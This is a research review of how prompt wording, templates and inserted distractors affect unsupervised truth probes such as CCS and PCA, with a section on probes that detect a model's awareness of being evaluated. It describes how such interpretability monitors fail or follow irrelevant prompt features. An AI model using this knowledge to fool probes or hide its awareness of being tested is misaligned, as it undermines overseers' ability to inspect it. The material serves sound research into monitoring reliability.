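Two probes trained on different templates would probably differ somewhat even if the template had no effect, because CCS depends on its random starting weights. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.78, across five datasets, between the directions of CCS probes that differed only in those weights. It was 0.88 for the decoder of UnifiedQA and 0.53 for GPT-Neo. A cosine of 0.7 between probes from two templates would therefore be weak evidence that the template mattered, and for GPT-Neo it would be no evidence.

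Probes can also have very different directions but give nearly the same answers. On IMDb with DeBERTa, Fry and colleagues report 95.5 percent accuracy for CCS and 95.0 percent for the PCA probe, with an average cosine of about 0.06 between the PCA direction and the CCS directions. Two probes with those accuracies must agree on at least 90.5 percent of the test reviews. Comparing probes' answers question by question is therefore a better way to find out whether the choice of training template matters in practice than comparing their weights.

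Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions across prompts using probes trained with labels, which push every probe towards truth. CCS and PCA probes don't use labels, so their directions could diverge more across prompts.

### Training on one template and testing on all

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on a single template in a smaller experiment on how much data the method needs. They trained on 1, 2, 4 or more contrast pairs from one template per model and dataset, then tested the probe on all of that dataset's templates. They repeated this with 32 random samples of each size and averaged the accuracies.

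More pairs helped, but CCS often did well with few. A single pair was sometimes enough, though results varied widely between datasets. A probe that relied mainly on a feature found only in its training template should have failed on most of the others, so these results are partial evidence that one template can be enough.

The choice of template weakens the evidence. For each model and dataset, Burns and colleagues picked the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which cannot be measured without labels. Truth also seems likely to be unusually salient in templates where the model answers well, so a randomly chosen template might do worse.

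This experiment's probe is also trained on fewer templates and far fewer pairs than the pooled probe in the main experiment. If it does worse, either difference could be the reason. A fair comparison would hold the number of pairs fixed, for example by training one probe on 540 pairs from one template and another on 60 pairs from each of nine.

When the probe was trained on a single contrast pair, the normalization means must have come from more texts than that pair. Subtracting means computed from the pair alone would turn both halves into zero and leave nothing to learn. "A single contrast pair" therefore describes the data used to fit the probe's weights, not all the unlabelled text the procedure needed.

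### The direct comparison

Farquhar and colleagues compared probes trained with multiple templates, as Burns and colleagues had used, with probes trained with a single "standard" template, a comparison missing from the original CCS results. They used three datasets and three models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran each method from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

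| Dataset | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | one slightly worse | one slightly worse | about equal |
| IMDb (film reviews) | one slightly better | about equal | about equal |
| DBpedia (topics) | about equal | one slightly better | about equal |

Using many templates had no major effect overall. On IMDb with Chinchilla, the single template gave less variation between random starts. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that multiple templates did not systematically improve the methods and complicated the experiments, so they used one template in the rest of their work.

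In the same paper's random-word experiments, the unsupervised probes for T5-11B on DBpedia scored around chance, although logistic regression could solve the task. One template's slight advantage there means little because the probes being compared are all poor. The BoolQ difference is more interesting because the task is harder, and Chinchilla's accuracy on it was not high even with ordinary prompts. Truth may be less salient there, which would make a probe more likely to find template-specific features instead, and pooling templates would weaken those features. But the standard BoolQ template may also just be worse than the average one. Repeating the comparison with each template in turn as the single one would distinguish these explanations.

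A more serious limitation is that the comparison seems to leave out prompts with distracting features. It sets the standard template against templates like those of Burns and colleagues, and its description mentions no random words at the end of the text and no opinion from Alice. It therefore measures whether many templates help on ordinary benchmarks, where truth is often already the most salient feature. On IMDb, Chinchilla's probes scored highly with the default prompt, so additional templates had little to correct.

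The null result is thus weak evidence against using many templates to remove distractors. The experiments in which probes learned "Banana" or Alice's opinion used a single template, so they don't show whether using many would have helped. The variance calculation suggests that pooling would not have helped, but that averaging activations might have if the experimenter had redrawn the word or opinion for each version. Testing this would require comparing one template with many, using the same distractor, and reporting the results for pooling and averaging separately.

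### Later work on CCS and PCA probes

Later studies of the two probes mostly varied things other than the number of templates. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes software that trains CCS probes and a variant with a paraphrase-invariance term. The software would make it fairly easy to compare different numbers of templates, but the paper reports no such comparison.

Schouten and Bloem varied the random start and the token at which they read the activations. The choice of token greatly affected the PCA probe on Amazon reviews, where its accuracy was 94 percent at the answer word and 53 percent at the full stop right after it. Truth was still easy to find at the full stop, where the second principal component reached 92 percent and CCS had a median of 93 percent, but the direction of greatest variance now represented something else. On IMDb, the PCA probe scored 87 percent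 at both positions.

This matters for the number of templates because templates can end differently. A PCA probe trained only on texts ending in a full stop might learn a different feature from one trained on texts ending in the answer. With a method this sensitive, a single punctuation mark could determine the result of a comparison based on one standard template.

Canavan and colleagues combined many different probes applied to the same prompts. Their ensembles contained 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In the fully unsupervised version, each new probe labels the training set and receives a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The negative weight prevents probes with opposite signs from cancelling out. These ensembles improved robustness to some salient features but did not fully solve the problem. They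 provide little evidence about combining many templates, because an opinion stated in the prompt is present in the activations that every member of the ensemble uses.

Recent evidence from another kind of probe suggests that probes trained under one prompt can perform worse under another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes under a shorter, "minimal" prompt. On one prediction task, AUROC fell by 8.1 points for a probe used on the same model it was trained on, but most of the other changes under the minimal prompt were within a few points. By comparison, moving such probes to a different language model while keeping the standard prompt lowered AUROC by 4.1 points on average. Training on several prompts would not necessarily recover the loss seen under the minimal prompt.

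### Averaging scores at test time

Many templates can also improve accuracy after training, if the experimenter averages one probe's scores over several versions of each test question.

Suppose a probe is right 70 percent of the time in each of three templates, with independent errors. Taking the majority answer gives an accuracy of

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784,$$

or 78.4 percent, although nobody has retrained the probe. If it makes the same mistakes in all three templates, the accuracy stays at 70 percent. Real probes will usually fall somewhere between, since a difficult review is likely to be difficult in any wording.

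EleutherAI, a research group that developed a successor to CCS called VINC-S, reported in 2024 that "ensembling" had a large effect on its probes' performance. In its ensembling, the group always took the difference between the scores of a contrast pair's two halves and then averaged over paraphrases. The reported effect combines both steps, so it is unclear how much the paraphrases contributed. Taking the difference is itself often necessary for good performance, and CCS already uses both halves for each prediction.

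Using several templates has a similar benefit for language models' ordinary answers, without a probe. *Mind Your Format* (2024) gave models a few worked examples in the prompt and combined each model's predictions over five templates. Accuracy rose for every model and prediction method tested, but each model had to be run five times per question.

The 71.2 percent that Burns and colleagues report for CCS does not include this benefit. They scored each template separately and averaged the accuracies, so a probe's errors on different templates could not cancel out. EleutherAI's evaluations include the benefit for every probe. Comparing a single-template accuracy from one study with an ensembled score from another would therefore mix the effect of training on more templates with the effect of ensembling at test time. To separate them, an experimenter would train probes on one template and on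 many, then score both sets on the same questions with and without ensembling.

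## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt while keeping its questions and answers the same can change an unsupervised probe's accuracy by more than ten points. The model may represent truth equally well under both wordings but less prominently under one, so the unsupervised probe misses it. Alternatively, the new wording may change what the model computes about the answer. A probe trained with labels helps distinguish these explanations because it can find truth even when truth isn't represented prominently.

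### An instruction to answer literally

Farquhar and colleagues tested three wordings on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired each question with a randomly chosen true or false answer, then made a contrast pair by ending one copy with "True" and the other with "False". The default prompt contained only the question, the answer and "Is this answer true or false?" The "literal" prompt began with an instruction to interpret the question literally, research the answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt presented the same instruction as one given to Professor Smith. The instruction came from the TruthfulQA paper, where it had improved models' generated answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied it verbatim to test a prompt people might use anyway.

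Accuracy on Chinchilla-70B was poor with the default prompt over the usual 50 random starts per method. Both longer prompts raised it, especially for the PCA probe and for k-means, which sorts the activation differences into two clusters. The paper shows these accuracies in plots, without exact figures. Since the literal prompt also raised accuracy, the improvement doesn't depend on a named character.

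The strong result comes from one model and one dataset, and the effect was much less clear on the other two models. Most accuracies for T5-11B were near chance whatever the prompt. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the only clear difference was that k-means was more accurate with the professor prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to irrelevant aspects of a prompt. If the methods detected truth, an instruction to interpret questions literally shouldn't matter. But the instruction may be relevant. TruthfulQA questions are hard because a popular answer competes with the correct one, and a warning about myths could affect which of them the model treats as correct. As its inventors pointed out, CCS can only work if the model evaluates the statement while reading it. So a probe might detect the model's evaluation under all three prompts, but be more accurate under two of them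 because the evaluation is better.

Even on this reading, an experimenter without labels could not see that the literal prompt gives the more accurate probe.

The labelled probe's accuracy in this experiment doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because Farquhar and colleagues report it on the probe's training data. That accuracy can be high even if the probe would fail on new questions.

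### The same instruction with a labelled probe

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes trained on labelled data. They used CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe for each prompt on 70 percent of the data and tested it on held-out questions. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent for Mistral-7B, and the last row gives the model's own zero-shot accuracy.

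| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA probe | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS, mean of 50 runs | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the default prompt had not removed the information about truth. The PCA probe missed much of this information with the default prompt but found nearly all of it with the other two. This favours salience as the explanation. The instruction seems to have made truth account for more of the variance without making it easier for the labelled probe to detect.

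Mistral-7B's own answers also suggest that the instruction did not simply make the model better at judging statements, because its zero-shot accuracy fell by seven points with the professor prompt. The instruction had no consistent effect on the accuracy of two other models. Llama-3-8B scored 69, 64 and 72 percent with the three prompts, and Phi-2 scored 54, 59 and 54 percent.

Laurito and colleagues instead infer that there was no distractor to remove and that the knowledge feature itself differs in quality between prompts, because cluster normalization, their remedy for distractors, changed none of the accuracies by more than a point. This inference seems too strong. Cluster normalization removes only features that divide the questions into recognizable groups, and a distractor that varies gradually from question to question might not do that. A worse knowledge feature is also hard to reconcile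 with a labelled accuracy that stays at 81 percent.

Probes trained with different prompts may have equal labelled accuracy but find different truth directions. One test would be to apply the probe trained with the professor prompt to activations from the default prompt. If accuracy stayed near 79 percent, the direction must also be present in the default-prompt activations. Neither paper reports this test.

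The difference matters in practice whatever its cause, because two probes with accuracies of 66 and 79 percent on the same questions must give different answers to at least 13 percent of them.

Laurito and colleagues also repeated the test on TruthfulQA, although they had manually inspected the dataset and judged many of its questions ambiguous. Accuracy varied so much in all three settings that they drew no conclusion, even after testing other layers and two more models. The original Chinchilla result therefore has no clear replication on its own dataset, and the CommonClaim result is better evidence that this instruction affects unsupervised probes.

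### A prefix of wrong answers

In the original CCS experiments, Burns and colleagues tried to make the model's output worse by putting seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. According to this prefix, people in the United States live for 10 years, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then be more likely to answer the next question wrongly, even if it represents the right answer internally.

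The prefix had this effect on only one model, UnifiedQA. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the prefix, averaged over datasets and templates. As before, the mean leaves out T0.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
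| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| Mean | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 |

UnifiedQA's answers got much worse while CCS got slightly better, as one would hope if the probe detects what the model knows rather than what it outputs. With DeBERTa, by contrast, CCS lost about three points and the model's answers lost less than one.

The UnifiedQA result also depends on which part of the model the probe uses. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The figures in the table come from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder's activations instead, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. They take this as a sign that activations further from the output are more robust. Most models today have only a decoder, so their users would have to find a suitable layer without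 labels to check the choice.

It is doubtful that the prefix misled the model. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so accuracy may have fallen only because the prompt looked unusual. On movie reviews, the prefix did shift UnifiedQA's most likely next words from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant ones, many of them numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false text, but it fits equally well with the model imitating the format of short factual answers, whether true or false.

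The experiment is a fairly mild test of distractors, because every text gets the same prefix and normalization removes whatever the prefix adds equally to all of them. The results with the prefix use the same setting as the main experiment, so Burns and colleagues presumably trained the probes on prefixed texts too. If so, the results show that CCS can still find truth when prompts have a strange prefix, but not that a probe trained on ordinary prompts would keep working after one is added.

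### Rewording the statement itself

Templates change the text around a statement, but Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the statements themselves in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added one to five typos, inserted punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, reversed the order of clauses like the film character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label.

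Haller and colleagues tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets, using a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own stated probability that a statement is true. They trained the probes with labels and retrained them on each altered version of the data. A fall in accuracy therefore means that truth became harder to read from the activations, even for a probe trained on the new wording.

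On the original statements of the simplest dataset, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as the text became more unusual. Haller and colleagues measured unusualness by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the words of a text poorly, and fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that the ability to separate true statements from false ones declines faster as perplexity rises.

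For Llama 3.1 8B and the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.43 on the simplest dataset and −1.76 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The slope varied even more between models. On the simplest dataset, it was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so they are safer to use for ranking than as points of AUROC. A flat slope can also mean that a probe had little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues therefore excluded the smallest Llama model, whose AUROC was only 0.59 at the start, from their comparison of sizes.

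The effect also depended on the kind of rewording. Translation made truth considerably harder to detect, although it hardly changed perplexity. Negation had no effect on either trained probe. Even for MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in an ordinary test, AUROC fell about as steeply as for the full set, though it started higher.

This is the best evidence that wording can change the model's representation of truth and not just its salience. But typos and stray punctuation are much harsher changes than the differences between normal templates. Haller and colleagues say they would have preferred natural paraphrases, but that these are hard to generate reliably.

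If some wordings weaken truth, they also make averaging less effective, so adding odd wordings for variety could make the results worse. In the earlier variance example, averaging activations needed at least 10 versions to overcome the redrawn distractor of strength 3. Suppose truth keeps its strength of 1 in half of the versions but drops to 0.2 in the rest. Its average strength is then 0.6 and its variance 0.36, and the experimenter needs at least 26 versions.

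*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examines methods for detecting whether a model knows the answer to a question, including a labelled probe on the model's activations. For Mistral-7B on 1,000 MMLU questions, adding extra spaces to the prompt changed the probe's classification of 20 percent of the questions, and adding a single worked example changed it for 44 percent. The model's answers changed less, at least with the extra spaces. Among questions that the probe classed as known both times, the model gave the same answer to 95 percent. This probe estimates whether a model knows an answer, not whether a statement is true, but the result suggests that small changes in format can affect a probe more than they affect the model's answers.

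A probe should be sensitive to some changes in wording. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to harmful statements and their negations in 16 models. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models that had kept harmful and safe statements apart, so in those models the probe had been using the meaning of "not", not just the presence of an extra word. A similar control in truth probing could check whether a probe's output changes when, and only when, a rewording changes the answer.

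### Thirty-six framings of identical tasks

All of these experiments compare a handful of wordings. The most systematic study of how a probe depends on its prompt is *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026). It examines probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, rather than probes for truth. These probes also rely on labels, because the experimenter knows which prompts announce a test.

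Researchers build such a probe by collecting activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. The probe's direction is the difference between the two mean activations. They then measure how well this direction separates a fixed set of new texts and use the result as the model's score. Two earlier studies used such scores to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and they found opposite trends.

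Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of describing ordinary use, then paired them in every combination, which gave 36 directions per model. The task text inside the framings was identical to the byte. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 across layers, measured on 400 texts. The table shows three of the pairs for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three pairs announce the evaluation in the same words, as a trial that an oversight team is watching, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

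| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an application's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models seem more aware of being tested than smaller ones with the agent framing, but less aware with the chat framing. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The correlations from both earlier studies lie within this range.

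A correlation over four models could easily be noise. To check this, Noël split the 400 texts into random halves, calculated each pair's trend on each half, and repeated this 20 times. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of texts. The trend therefore depends mostly on the framing, not on which texts were tested. The trend's sign also varied with the framing in six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2.

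The direction depends much more on the wording of the framings than on the task text. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but with different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures cover ten models from four families. Reading the activations at the last token instead of averaging over all tokens gave similar cosines of 0.98 and 0.35.

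According to the earlier formula for truth directions that vary, if truth directions from different templates had a cosine of 0.375, an experimenter would need to average over at least 23 templates instead of 10 to overcome the same distractor.

Truth directions probably differ less across prompt wordings than evaluation-awareness directions do. An evaluation-awareness direction is the difference between two framings, so the wording of both directly affects it. CCS and the PCA probe use the same template for both halves of a contrast pair, so much of the effect of the template's wording cancels in the difference. The wording can still affect the direction indirectly, by changing how the model processes the answer.

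### Why more prompts help and more items do not

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a statistical framework that divides the variance in measurements among its sources, including the conditions of measurement. For the four Qwen2.5 models, only 0.8 percent of the variance came from consistent differences between models. Much of the rest came from interactions, where a prompt raises one model's score and lowers another's.

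In the table above, for example, the 7B model scores higher than the 0.5B model with the agent framing (0.217 to 0.170) but lower with the chat framing (0.188 to 0.242). Using a million texts instead of 400 would make these scores more precise, but the models' order would still reverse between the two framings. Finding out whether one model tends to score higher requires testing more framings.

The generalizability coefficient expresses this in one number. It estimates how much of the variance in a comparison between models would carry over to new prompts and new test items:

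$$G(k, n) = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{k}V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{1}{n}V_{\text{item}} + \frac{1}{kn}V_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ and $V_{\text{item}}$ are the variances from the interaction of models with prompts and with test items, respectively, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. The experimenter averages over $k$ prompts and $n$ blocks of items. A value of 1 would mean that the comparison carries over perfectly, and 0.8 is a conventional target. The formula leaves out effects that raise all models' scores equally, because they don't change the models' order.

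Adding items reduces only the terms divided by $n$. The prompt interaction is divided by $k$ alone, so it stays the same. With a single prompt, Noël obtained a coefficient of 0.018, which an unlimited number of items would raise to only 0.021. This implies that the prompt interaction is about 47 times as large as the variance between models, since $1/(1 + 47) \approx 0.021$. Averaging over ten prompts would cut this ratio to 4.7. With an unlimited number of prompts and the original items, the coefficient would reach 0.541.

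Even that is below 0.8, so with the variances measured for Qwen2.5, no number of prompts is enough unless the experimenter also adds items. Noël's more practical estimate is about nine prompts, but it assumes that the models really differ by as much as the published scores suggest. For OLMo-2, whose models differed more consistently, ten prompts would be enough based on the measured variances.

These figures treat the prompts as independent, but the 36 pairs contain only six framings of each kind, and pairs that share a framing tend to give similar results. Assuming independence gave a coefficient of 0.629 for the whole design, while accounting for the shared framings gave 0.257. On the stricter calculation, a coefficient of 0.8 would require 56 ways of announcing an evaluation.

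The exact values are uncertain because the main analysis used only four models from one family. Differences between models accounted for 3.2 percent of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1 percent in OLMo-2. When Noël calculated the single-prompt coefficient the same way for all three families, it ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. The interaction with prompts was larger than the interaction with items in all three families, but the ratio ranged from 13.4 in Qwen2.5 to only 2.1 in OLMo-2.

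Noël also tested 12 implementations of the procedure that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to leave out and how the file marks line breaks. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other single source. These results support reporting the score for every prompt instead of a summary, stating such implementation details, and comparing each score with that of a direction built from shuffled labels. The shuffled-label comparison matters because the test texts were easy to tell apart by vocabulary alone, with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël shuffled the labels behind the directions of one earlier study, the resulting meaningless directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published scores.

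### Applying the design to truth probes

The numbers from evaluation awareness may not hold for truth probes, but the design would be easy to reuse. An experimenter could train a separate CCS probe on each of, say, ten templates for several models, test all the probes on the same questions, and calculate how much of the variance in accuracy comes from the models, the templates and their interaction. None of the experiments on TruthfulQA or CommonClaim used enough prompts for this. Their 50 random starts make the average accuracy for each prompt more precise, as extra items would, but cannot make up for having only three prompts. The literal and professor prompts also share almost all of their text, so they are closer to one alternative wording than to two.

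The same caution applies when prompts combine wordings with speakers. Six wordings and six speakers give 36 prompts, but an average over those prompts still depends on only six speakers.

For a single model, the experimenter may care more about whether a probe gives each question a stable score. The coefficient can measure this too, with questions taking the place of models:

$$G(k) = \frac{V_{\text{question}}}{V_{\text{question}} + \frac{1}{k}V_{\text{version}}},$$

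where $V_{\text{question}}$ is the variance between questions and $V_{\text{version}}$ is the variance between versions of the same question. More questions would not raise this coefficient, but more templates would.

A high coefficient would show that the score is stable, but not that it tracks truth. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of truth, which is 1 or −1, and a distractor, which is 3 or −3. If the experimenter redraws the distractor for every version, the coefficient is $1/(1 + 9) = 0.1$ with one template and reaches 0.8 with 36 templates. If the distractor is fixed for each question, the score is the same in every version, so the coefficient is 1 with any number of templates. But the distractor then determines the sign of every score, so the probe is right only half the time if the distractor is unrelated to truth.

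## Experiments that insert a speaker's opinion into the prompt

A label-free probe can track an opinion that the prompt attributes to someone, even when that opinion is random. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a character named Alice, and later studies found similar but often weaker effects in other models. Nearly all of these experiments give each question one opinion in one template, so they measure how strongly an opinion influences a probe, but not whether the probe would still follow the opinion if it changed between versions of a question.

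### Random words as a simpler case

A random word is a cleaner distractor than an opinion because it is unrelated to the task. After Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" to the IMDb reviews, the label-free probes on Chinchilla-70B fell to 50 percent accuracy on sentiment. The PCA probe and k-means separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes also separated the two words with perfect accuracy, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

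The same two words had less effect on DBpedia. The direction of greatest variance in Chinchilla's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones, and the direction of second-greatest variance separated the two words. The PCA probe and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS sometimes classified examples by the answer and sometimes by the word. The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant, though some of its CCS probes still learned the word.

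### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets rarely contain anything like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues replaced the word with Alice's opinion, which was positive for a random half of the reviews and negative for the rest. They introduced her in the prompt as an expert and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers."

They scored each probe twice, once against the sentiment of the review and once against Alice's opinion. Her opinion is random, so it matches the sentiment about half the time. A probe that always follows her opinion scores 100 percent on opinion and about 50 percent on sentiment, and a probe that always follows sentiment does the reverse. When Alice is wrong, an answer can't match both her opinion and the sentiment, so the two accuracies add up to at most about 150 percent.

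CCS, the PCA probe and k-means all scored high on Alice's opinion and low on sentiment when tested on IMDb with Chinchilla. The CCS probes had split into two groups with the random words, but they did not do so here. A plot of the activation differences showed two clear clusters, one for each of Alice's opinions, with positive and negative reviews forming subgroups inside them. The model therefore still represented the sentiment, but less prominently.

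The label-free methods also found Alice's view more often than not on the other datasets, BoolQ and DBpedia, and with the two T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of times the prompt stated her opinion from zero to seven, using sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." One mention was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, and even with five its CCS probes were more divided than those of the other models. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made this model more robust. The comparison with T5-11B supports this explanation, because T5-FLAN-XXL is a fine-tuned version of that model, but it involves only one pair of models.

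The sentence about everyone copying Alice makes the result harder to interpret. Because of that sentence, a model trained to predict text would probably assign a high probability to Alice's word after "I think it is". A probe might therefore detect the likelier continuation, which would match Alice's opinion only because the prompt includes that sentence.

Other models' answers suggest that they do not always read the prompt this way. Laurito and colleagues used the same introduction and measured how often each model itself gave the right answer. A model that copied Alice every time would be right about half the time. Phi-3 was right 92 percent of the time with her opinion in the prompt and 93 percent without it. When her opinion was added, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68 to 59 percent, while Phi-2's rose from 54 to 68 percent. But Alice's opinion affected probes most strongly on other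 models, and removing the sentence from the Chinchilla prompts would be a more direct test.

### An opinion or two matching words

These results cannot rule out the other explanation that Farquhar and colleagues mention, in which the probe detects only whether Alice's word matches the answer word. Such a probe would give exactly the same answers as one that detects her opinion. Repeating her opinion doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because each repetition makes her view more emphatic and adds another word to match.

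Changing the wording could separate the two explanations. If the prompt included "Alice gave the film five stars", there would be no matching word, so a probe that still followed her would have to use the meaning of the sentence. Negation would be a stricter test, because "Alice doesn't think it is positive" contains "positive" but expresses the opposite opinion, so the two explanations predict opposite answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a similar negated format, in which the user doubts a particular answer, but uses it to train labelled probes that detect sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim).

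Changing only the speaker would not expose either kind of probe. If Alice calls a review negative in one template and Bob calls it negative in another, the opinion and the matching word stay the same, so a probe that follows either one gives consistent answers. Using many speakers therefore helps only to the extent that they disagree about the same question.

### Alice's unstated opinion

Alice, who is anti-capitalist, answers wrongly only when the topic is a company, and the model has to infer her next answer from this pattern. Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset in which half of the texts were about companies. They used only the other half to decide which side of each probe meant "true". A probe that follows Alice's answers should then be right on almost all of that half and wrong on almost all of the texts about companies.

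Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla behaved this way. As with the random words, they differed from the probes that gave the correct topic only in their starting weights. Alice's opinion had little effect on the PCA probe and k-means, which stayed accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues still regard these methods as sensitive to the prompt, because the activation differences formed four clusters that a probe could divide either by the correct choice or by Alice's. This is weaker evidence than the CCS result, since the activations contained a direction for Alice's answers but neither method selected it.

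The effect was also specific to Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate on all topics with both versions of the prompt. T5-11B's CCS probes, again with both versions, scored much higher on companies than on the other topics (about 60 percent), apparently because they had learned to recognize companies and little else.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller models and could not reproduce the effect. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on texts about companies despite the anti-capitalist prompt, a few were near chance, and none came close to zero. The PCA probe classified every text correctly. The researchers think model size is the most likely reason, since Mistral-7B has about a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and may represent Alice's answers less clearly.

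The models' own answers complicate this explanation. The table shows what percentage of each model's answers gave the correct topic when Alice answered honestly and when she avoided companies.

| Model | Companies, honest Alice | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, honest Alice | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
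| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

All three models usually gave the wrong topic for companies, as Alice would. Llama-3-8B did so 83 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also made many more mistakes on the other topics, so they had not learned her rule exactly, but they clearly responded to it. Small models can therefore use Alice's behaviour, even though the probes didn't detect it.

This may be due to where the probe reads the activations. The model predicts Alice's answer before it appears in the text, but the probe reads the activations after it. By then the model is predicting what comes next, which in the worked examples is usually a remark about the real topic and whether Alice named it. Whether her answer is correct may therefore help predict that remark more than whether it was expected. Reading the activations at an earlier token would not test this explanation for CCS, because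 the two halves of a contrast pair are identical until the answer.

Using many speakers is more promising with this version of Alice than with one who states random opinions. Her wrong answers about companies come from her character, so a speaker with no objection to capitalism would answer the same questions differently, while the topic of each text would stay the same. A probe that followed the speaker would then contradict itself when the speaker changed. But if most speakers believed the same myth, that probe would be nearly as consistent as one that followed the truth.

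### Cluster normalization

Cluster normalization tries to remove a distractor without knowing what it is and without a second version of any question. Instead of having the experimenter group the prompts by Alice's opinion and normalize each group separately, Laurito and colleagues let a clustering algorithm find the groups. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect the last-token activations for both halves of every contrast pair, as for ordinary CCS.
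2. Average the two halves of each pair. The effect of the answer word largely cancels, and so does the truth of the completed text, because one half is true and the other false. What remains is mainly what the halves share, such as the random word or Alice's opinion.
3. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
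4. Within each cluster, subtract one mean from the "positive" halves and another from the "negative" halves, and rescale each set.
5. Train CCS or the PCA probe on the result.

In the earlier XOR example, the random word shifted the difference between the halves by 2 in Banana reviews and by −2 in Shed reviews, and ordinary normalization removed neither shift. If the algorithm puts the Banana reviews into one cluster and the Shed reviews into another, the cluster means are 2 and −2, and subtracting each mean within its own cluster removes the word's effect completely. The truth signal remains as long as each cluster contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, because it then contributes zero to the cluster mean.

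At test time, Laurito and colleagues returned to ordinary normalization because new data might not belong to any of the training clusters. The table shows percentage accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B on held-out IMDb reviews. The CCS figures are averages over 50 probes.

| Probe | Random word, ordinary | Random word, cluster | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
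| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| PCA probe | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | – | 85 | – |

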